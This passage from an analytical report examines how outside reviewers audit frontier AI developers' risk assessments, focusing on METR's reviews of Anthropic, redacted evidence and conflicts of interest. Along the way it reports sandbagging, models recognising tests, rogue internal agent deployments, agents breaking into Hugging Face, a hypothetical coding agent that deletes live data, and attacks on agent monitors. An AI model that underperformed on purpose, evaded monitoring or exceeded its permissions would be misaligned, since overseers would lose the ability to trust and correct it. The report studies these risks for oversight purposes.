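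A reviewer may also depend on someone other than the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement and report freely, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access. Under this definition, evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests and keep assessing models over time.

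Kenya's AI safety institute shows why they add these conditions. In a joint exercise by several countries' institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers built test tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running any models. The Kenyan researchers made a real contribution, but the record doesn't show whether they could have checked the results alone. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Groups that designed an evaluation but didn't control the resources it ran on never achieved more than partial independence.

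### What each kind of access reveals

With *black-box access*, a reviewer can send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer does. To test a coding agent, the reviewer could set up copies of customers' systems, assign hundreds of clean-up tasks and count the wrongful deletions. A single wrongful deletion proves that the agent can make this mistake. If there are none, the agent may be safe, but it may also have recognised the test, or the reviewer may not have thought of the right task. The reviewer also can't confirm that customers get the version that was tested.

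*Grey-box access* adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the intermediate results it computes on its way to an answer. Some people would count a model's written reasoning as grey-box information, but Brundage and colleagues include it in their lowest level of access, alongside black-box testing. This reasoning is valuable. OpenAI gave several outside organisations direct access to it so that they could look for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The coding agent's reasoning might show whether the agent mistook a live database for a test copy or knew it was live and deleted it anyway.

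*White-box access* means access to a model's weights and internal activity, often with permission to retrain it. A reviewer can then check whether a dangerous ability that seems to be missing reappears after a little training, or suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Even with this access, researchers can interpret only part of what they see inside a model.

*Documentary access* covers the company as well as the model, including training records, internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and interviews with staff. In register entry R-014, much of the coding agent's residual risk came from badly placed backups. A reviewer could not learn about the backups from the model's weights, but would quickly find the support engineer's warning in the register.

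A reviewer could have one of these kinds of access without another, such as the model's weights without the company's documents, or the reverse. The right combination depends on the claim being checked. To check that a model can't help a novice make a weapon, the reviewer needs a version with the safeguards off, while checking that the company followed its own release procedure requires decision records and people to interview.

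Reviewers also have to decide what to conclude when a company refuses access. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference if the refusal lacks a good justification, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could avoid a bad finding by refusing access. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that harsh scoring can make ratings less credible. A project called AI Lab Watch initially gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff, who knew more, then trusted the ratings less. Kalkar and colleagues propose that reviewers report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result. That seems the best choice because it is accurate and still gives the company a reason to disclose more, provided that customers and regulators don't read it as a pass.

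### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to show how much confidence an audit can support. A level is not a grade for the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box tests of several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents; basic safeguard failures | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
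| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box tests, extensive documents, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
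| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and confirming that staff followed the release procedure. The auditor also checks that the model being tested is the one customers use.

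At Level 3, the review covers the whole company and the developer no longer pays for it. Level 4 draws on arms control, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as one of the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027 if serious investment began soon. The embedded arrangements that began in autumn 2026 appear to provide some of the access that level 2 requires. But employee-like access isn't enough for a level 2 audit, because reviewers also have to reproduce tests, examine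 how staff make decisions in practice and have enough time for both.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost figures are loose guesses. If they are even roughly right, money isn't the main obstacle for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Finding specialists is harder than paying the fees, and each higher level requires more specialists for longer.

Higher levels are mostly meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from an accurate finding about one part of it. For example, an audit of the public coding agent might be accurate, but the company's own engineers might run a stronger version with wider permissions. Someone might loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might carry it out in pieces when an agent chains several tools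 together. The public service might be well protected while thieves can still reach the model's weights through the training computers.

An auditor who examines only a sample of a company's models can miss serious faults. Suppose a company runs 40 versions of its models, two of which lack a required safeguard, and an auditor examines eight chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes neither faulty version is (32 × 31) ÷ (40 × 39), or about 64%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to examine 31 of the 40. If the company chooses the eight, the auditor may have no chance of finding either. Who sets the scope of a review can therefore matter more than the quality of the tests.

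### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, published its first standard, AEF-1, in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for a single independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need:

- technical access that at least lets them put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally lets them see inside it;
- enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results;
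- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

AEF-1 also covers openness about methods. Evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their pay can't depend on the findings.

Reviewers have had trouble getting the time and computing power that the conditions call for. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of very short deadlines and limited information about models. A developer that grants every formal freedom can still get a shallow review if it delivers the model four days before launch. The condition on presentation is the hardest to reconcile with current contracts, because an evaluator doesn't fully control how the results appear if the developer must approve the report for accuracy.

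AEF-1 is useful for judging a review that is already under way. It gives less guidance on whether an evaluator could get access, or would still have it next year. Adan and colleagues designed their own framework partly to cover those questions.

### What the Frontier Model Forum expects from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs that its member companies give to outside assessors.

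The first is *confirmation*, or checking the developer's own assessment. Assessors might rerun tests whose results fell just short of a threshold, or ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbes. They might also look for weak steps in the argument from the test results to the decision. Rerunning a test can reveal that a small change in wording, or a scoring error, produced the original result. Reading the argument can't reveal this, and the Forum admits that documents describe a safeguard's intended design, which may differ from how it works.

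For *robustness*, assessors use their own methods, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards. A conclusion is more likely to be right if different methods lead to it. *Supplementation* means providing skills the developer lacks, for example by having a biosecurity expert design a test.

External experts check a developer's conclusions when they confirm them or test their robustness. Experts who supplement an internal assessment improve it, which is worthwhile, but their contribution becomes part of the work that someone else should later check. An outside firm that designs a weapons test and later confirms that the test is sound is reviewing its own work. If a system card states only that a company "worked with external experts", readers can't tell which of these roles the experts had.

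Outside reviewers may check a developer's tests rather than run their own for practical reasons. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat that, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results. It changed the process in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. The reviewers could judge the experiment's design, but they had to trust that OpenAI had run it as described.

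Shlegeris draws a similar line between producing facts and analysing evidence, and thinks that much of the literature, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, wrongly treats them as the same work. A security tester who breaks into a company's network produces a fact. An analyst who reads fifty such facts and judges the overall risk is doing a different job, which may require different skills and may not belong in the same organisation. Brundage and colleagues would answer that a lead auditor can hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. Both approaches leave the overall judgement to people who didn't run most of the tests.

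Reviews also differ in the standard they apply. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes *compliance* reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from *adequacy* reviews, which assess whether the framework and its use are good enough to control the risks. A company with a weak framework can pass a compliance review every year. Compliance is easier than adequacy for an outsider to judge because the company has already written down the rules.

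The Forum's report mostly describes what its members do. It leaves each developer to decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. There are good reasons to accept its claim that outsiders should complement internal teams rather than replace them, although the claim is also convenient for the members.

### What internal assessors do better

Internal assessors know more about a model than independent reviewers do because they have watched it develop, know which tests broke recently, and can consult the engineer who wrote its filter. Shlegeris expects that outsiders should produce only a fairly small part of the facts relevant to a risk analysis, even at the most dangerous time. Most evidence about a model consists of records that its developer generates anyway, and an outsider who tried to recreate them all would finish long after the launch.

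Internal assessment is also faster. An outside team must negotiate a contract, pass security checks and learn unfamiliar software before starting. An employee who sees a worrying result at noon can have the model's permissions restricted by the evening. OpenAI's finding about Astra took only a few days.

The need for secrecy is also a reason to prefer internal assessment. Every additional person with access to the weights, or to a list of a filter's weaknesses, is another possible source of a leak. Privacy law and export controls restrict who may see some of the material, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry one company's secrets to another. Clean rooms, company laptops and confidentiality agreements can reduce these risks, though they take time. But a developer can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse access, which is why Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator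 settle disputes over access.

Perhaps the greatest advantage of internal assessment is that it can influence a system's design early. An internal assessor at a design meeting can point out that a coding agent doesn't need permission to delete live databases, and the team can drop the permission before anyone builds a product around it. An outside reviewer who arrives a week before launch will find the same flaw when fixing it means breaking promises to customers.

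Embedding outside evaluators in a developer is partly an attempt to give them the advantages of internal assessors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders, too, should assess early. Its example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo traces the problem to a stage much earlier than when outsiders usually test.

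Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators who work inside a company on its terms may come to ask the questions that interest its developers and overlook what hospitals, employers and the public need to know. Apollo concedes in another paper, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The case for embedding is strong where the evidence exists only inside the company, but weaker for a product such as the coding agent, whose failures mostly happen on customers' computers.

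### Two different purposes

An internal assessment helps a company decide what to fix and whether to release a model, while an independent review helps other people decide whether to believe the company. Independent review demands the most of the reviewer when the evidence is private, because readers must rely on the reviewer's word. If all the evidence is public, a biased reviewer does less damage because anyone can check the reasoning.

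An invented example illustrates what independence adds. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a serious fault, and that assessors always approve the sound ones. The internal team has excellent access but is under pressure to launch, so it also approves 12 of the 20 faulty models. An independent reviewer with good access approves only 4 of the 20.

| Who must approve the model | Faulty models approved, out of 20 | Share of approved models that are faulty |
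|---|---|---|
| Internal team | 12 | 13% |
| Independent reviewer with good access | 4 | 5% |
| Independent reviewer with poor access, who misses 60% of faults | 12 | 13% |
| Internal team and well-informed reviewer, with unrelated mistakes | 2.4 | 3% |

The reviewer with poor access, though completely independent, gives no better assurance than the company does. Such a review could even do harm if customers trust it more than the company's own assessment. The last row is based on the assumption that the internal team and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. If the reviewer's four misses are all faults the internal team also missed, the share stays at 5%, so the internal approval adds nothing to the reviewer's.

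Reviewers are likely to share the developer's mistakes when they reuse its tests or think the way its staff do. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that shared social circles and ideas about risk could produce a "monoculture". None of the five questions would reveal this, because a reviewer can have separate funding, full access and the right to publish, yet have learned what to worry about from the same people as the developer. A second reviewer from a different field, such as hospital safety or insurance, may therefore add more than a second AI laboratory would.

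The two purposes also conflict when a reviewer gives advice. If an embedded evaluator suggests a better way to monitor a model and the company adopts it, the model becomes safer. But the evaluator now has a stake in the monitoring, so someone else should test whether the monitoring works.

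## Company risk assessments compared with outside reviews

Since 2025, outsiders have reviewed several developers' risk assessments in enough detail for readers to compare their conclusions with the developers'. METR wrote most of these reviews, and most are about Anthropic. METR has generally agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but doubted that Anthropic had shown this.

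### The first reviews, in 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that two Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which limited their errors but made them less useful. The exercise suggests that companies can publish results favorable to a competitor, although the models had already been released, so no launch depended on the outcome. Neither company was checking the other's claims about overall risk.

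OpenAI asked outside reviewers, including METR, to check its argument about risk before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. It had concluded that even the version it retrained to be dangerous fell short of High capability in biology and hacking. METR's *Updates* records that METR published an account of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up on 23 October, eleven weeks after the release. The reviewers didn't repeat OpenAI's experiment, so they produced no second estimate to compare with the company's.

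The first full comparison came that October, with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report assessed the risk that a misaligned Claude model might act on its own in a way that contributes substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". It mainly covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but Anthropic argued that the same rating would hold for future models within stated limits. Two of Anthropic's own researchers and METR reviewed the argument.

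Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could judge whether the redacted passages would have changed a reader's mind. METR agreed with the rating but disagreed with parts of the argument. It also warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. That warning applies to the later reviews to the extent that they depend on documents the developer wrote and selected.

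### Reviews in early 2026

Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. It published both reviews and explained how they differed, so readers can see what changed while the reviewer was involved. Anthropic also let METR read five passages that were not in the public version. METR had some evidence of its own, including a measurement of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete.

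In its first general risk report, from the same month, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR (2026) again published two versions of its review, in May, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but even the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The two judgements are compatible because METR had tested the model itself and could reach the same conclusion from its own evidence. People who had only Anthropic's report had less reason than METR to accept the rating.

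METR also tested some of the safeguards that such reports rely on. A staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's entry for March 2026. METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production systems, but METR hasn't verified this, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes.

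In a separate pilot that began in February 2026, METR started from its own question instead of a company's claim. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May, concerns *rogue deployments*, roughly cases in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission or control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered the month from 16 February. They let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR considered whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. It also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work.

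METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published, but had no editorial control. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text. Control over the evidence can still affect the wording, because an evaluator who can't publish the best support for a strong claim may make a weaker one. The advantage of this format is that four competitors faced the same questions at the same time, so none of them can treat a weakness they all share as another company's problem.

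### Anthropic's August 2026 report on misalignment

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document covering the period to 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic supports that rating with eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, roughly the ability to cause harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic then argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour without its knowledge. It also expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in particular situations. The remaining claims cover its safeguards, the completeness of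 its list of threats, and the possibility that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned.

Anthropic bases its judgement that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately hostile training, a review of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It considers each enough to show only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion comes from combining them, which works only if they don't share the same errors. Three unrelated pieces of evidence that each make misalignment five times less likely would together make it 125 times less likely. But if models can recognise tests, good results from this year's model and last year's may be misleading for the same reason, and the combined factor could be closer to five.

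Anthropic was less confident about its safeguards, which it thought only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody had detected. The low risk rating therefore depends heavily on the models being either unable to do covert harm or not prone to it.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared in October. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

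Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

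The October review doesn't support the low rating that Anthropic kept for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The reviewers had agreed with a low rating mainly because capabilities were limited, and that reason is weaker for a more capable model.

Anthropic also published Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model can find gaps in an argument, but its approval is weak evidence that models like it can be trusted.

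The most concrete failure in the August report concerns chemical and biological weapons, a part that neither of METR's two reviews covered. Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web put the number of conversations at 133 million. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and its disclosure amounted to a retroactive downgrade of the rating for known weapons. The people who wrote the February text thought the filters were on, so a reviewer of that text would have had little chance of finding the gap without checking whether the filters were running.

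### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

The August report also covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep up. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that Anthropic gave METR, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

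The public sentence may have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. Readers of the public version would probably conclude that the company was below the threshold, while readers of the private version would conclude that the company wasn't sure.

METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Models can cross such a threshold while the risk is still low, because it is meant to leave the company time to prepare. If the models did cross it in July without Anthropic realising, Anthropic lost some of that time.

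METR based its judgement on a much larger project, described in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of models, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

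Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their main measurement was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.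 Including models from all developers gives 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes. If progress is twice as fast as before, the increase is 100% of the old rate, and 80% of that increase brings the rate to 1.8 times the old one, which is short of a doubling. With the same share, a threefold speed-up gives 2.6 times the old rate, well past the threshold, and a 1.3-fold speed-up gives 1.24 times. METR's range of plausible values therefore leaves open whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

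In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Those gains may not speed up research as much, because an engineer who writes an experiment's code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for it to run and then learn nothing useful.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and METR was uncertain how far those gains carry over to the rest of a researcher's job.

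METR published its findings on 5 November. On 9 November, Anthropic released a system card stating that Mythos 5.2 hadn't triggered the threshold, but in its stock market filing the next day, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. METR's work may have contributed to this change, but its findings were already public when Anthropic released the system card. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such things, and the order of events can't show which reason mattered most.

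### The evaluation of Mythos 5.2 before its release

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 was much smaller. METR was not paid for the work. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text for the system card. METR could query an early snapshot of the model, and Anthropic answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for an interview. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but it had some uncertainty about this.

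These observations date from 23 September, 47 days before the release. By the time they appeared, METR had published its longer assessment, and it referred readers to that assessment for a view based on much more internal information.

METR had published two other evaluations on the same terms in September. METR (2026) had ten business days to query Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In its summary for Opus 5.5, METR (2026) wrote that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

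Full automation of research is much harder to reach than a doubling of its speed. A model could double the pace of research while people still chose every experiment, so METR's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 is consistent with Anthropic either having crossed its threshold or not. Readers can easily miss this difference when METR's summary appears in the same document as Anthropic's decision on the threshold.

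### What the comparisons can show

In October and November 2026, METR published conclusions about Anthropic on three subjects. The evidence behind them differs more than the overall verdicts do.

| Subject | METR's evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, models of July 2026 | Internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither | Risk low | Risk low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
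| Automated research, models of July 2026 | Private report, internal data, about fifteen interviews | Could redact any non-public information; removed most of the key evidence | Risk low; speed-up below a factor of 2 | Risk low; early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |
| Mythos 5.2, before release | Queries to an early snapshot, a questionnaire, an interview | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text | Research threshold not triggered | Full automation of AI research unlikely |

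This pattern doesn't show that developers' risk ratings are usually right, because nearly all the detailed comparisons involve one reviewer and one company that agreed to be reviewed. A company that invites criticism may be more careful than one that doesn't. METR's habits as a reviewer may also explain part of the pattern. If METR tends to accept ratings and criticise the arguments for them, its reviews will show the same pattern whatever the risk is.

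There is no control group for measuring how outside review affects a company's risk assessments. Anthropic revised its reports while METR was reviewing them, but nobody can know what it would have written if it hadn't expected METR to read them. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without outside reviewers, but too few companies build frontier models for that.

No one knows the true level of risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year if Anthropic is right and 10% a year if it is too optimistic. A year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance in the first case and a 90% chance in the second, so it is only weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 24 such years for the evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one.

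The reviews are more useful for showing where a public risk report differs from the private version, which an outsider can establish without knowing how dangerous the models are. METR found two such differences in the August report, in the descriptions of the monitoring and of the speed-up in research, and the public version was more reassuring in both.

### The dispute over redacted evidence

For its longer assessment, METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

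Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued against this kind of arrangement in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says it is too early to talk of auditing, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this are too vague to verify or refute. Cotra argues that outsiders should first investigate and produce evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can, because the industry can't agree on safety standards without knowing what each company does and how well it works.

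Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they mostly learn about from public documents because competitors find it hard to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could join the discussion. Everyone could also judge whether an evaluator's investigation was thorough or merely friendly to the company, which nobody can do from a verdict alone. Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

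Anthropic says it keeps evidence private because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish argued the details could also show other laboratories how to go faster.

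The argument about speed is serious because METR was studying the danger of AI progress becoming too fast. Publishing the evidence would add to that danger if it taught every competitor how to accelerate. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

Cotra's case is strongest for evidence about safeguards, since the public gains if a rival copies a better monitoring system. It is weaker for training methods. Findings that reveal a result but not a method competitors could use fall between the two. One example is Anthropic's private remark that it might have exceeded a factor of two, which was missing from the public report in August, when readers most needed it.

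In the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It has since promised narrower limits. Under the policy it announced in October, it can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in categories it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may also state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

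EconoTimes points out that Anthropic still decides whether a passage belongs in one of the categories. It compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement, which a bank can't do with its examiners. The company has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

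A company's formal rights over a review also don't reliably predict how much of it readers will see. In October, Anthropic could have vetoed the misalignment review but removed nothing. In November, it removed most of the key evidence from a project that had examined much more sensitive material. Companies may well redact more of evaluators' reports as evaluators get closer to the most important information.

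One remedy would be to let a second outside team read the redacted evidence and publish its own estimate of the speed-up. METR's staff were not unanimous, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might well reach a different number. Readers still couldn't check the evidence, but they could compare the two estimates to see how much the answer depends on who interprets the evidence.

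## What counts as a conflict of interest

Much of the evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations. When evidence is ambiguous, it matters what the interpreter stands to gain. In professional ethics, "conflict of interest" has a narrower meaning than in everyday use and doesn't imply that anyone has done wrong. People sometimes use the term more loosely, for any suspicious connection or as a polite word for corruption.

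### The definition

In 1993, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson wrote an influential definition of conflict of interest for medicine. A conflict exists when professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). Thompson later sat on a US Institute of Medicine committee that kept the idea almost unchanged. The committee's report, *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (Lo and Field, 2009), defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of such influence on actions as well as judgement.

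The *primary interest* is the purpose of the professional's role. For someone who assesses an AI model, that purpose is to judge correctly how much harm the model could do. A *secondary interest* might be money, promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary one. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, not because it corrupts more.

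A conflict of interest is the risk that a competing interest will distort someone's judgment. An assessor who owns shares in the developer has a conflict even if they reach the right answer.

A conflict of interest differs from bias, which is a systematic lean in the judgement itself. Bias can arise without any stake in the answer, for example when an assessor overrates a risk after reading about a recent accident. Burying a bad test result to protect the share price is misconduct, which the company needs to investigate, whereas conflict rules are meant to work before anything goes wrong. Two assessors who put the chance of an accident at 1% and 30% may simply disagree, and neither has a conflict unless one of them gains from the answer.

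Lo and Field also don't count conflicts between two duties as conflicts of interest. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw may have a duty to warn the public and a duty to the developer's customers to stay quiet until someone has fixed it. That is a dilemma, since neither duty is secondary. But whoever signs a risk assessment has taken on the job of getting the risk right, and the shareholders' gain is secondary to that job. A chief executive who signs one therefore can't treat the launch decision as a dilemma between duties to shareholders and to the public.

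In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Thompson (2009) says a conflict of interest exists when reasonable people who know the relevant facts, and how similar cases have turned out, would see a substantial risk. An evaluator whose husband owns the developer's shares has a conflict even if she never thinks about them. Sharing a surname with the developer's founder doesn't create a conflict if the two aren't related, though it might make a reporter suspicious until the reporter learns that. Thompson objects to the many policies that tell people to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict. Outsiders can't see motives, so they can only judge any conflict by how the circumstances look. Contrasting "apparent" with "actual" conflicts suggests that nothing is wrong until someone gives in to temptation, and it invites charges from people who don't know the facts.

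### Five threats from the accountants' code

The international code of ethics for accountants has a more detailed list, which names five threats to a professional's judgement. *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022), a guide from IFAC, the profession's global federation, explains how to weigh them. The accountant asks whether a "reasonable and informed third party" would find the threat acceptable, which is close to Thompson's test. The examples below are invented.

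| Threat | What could go wrong | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the judgement | An assessor's bonus depends on a launch by June |
| Self-review | People rely on their own or a colleague's earlier work without judging it properly | The engineer who built the coding agent's confirmation step rates how well it works |
| Advocacy | Promoting an employer's or client's position costs people their objectivity | A policy director who told legislators that a model was safe now edits its risk report |
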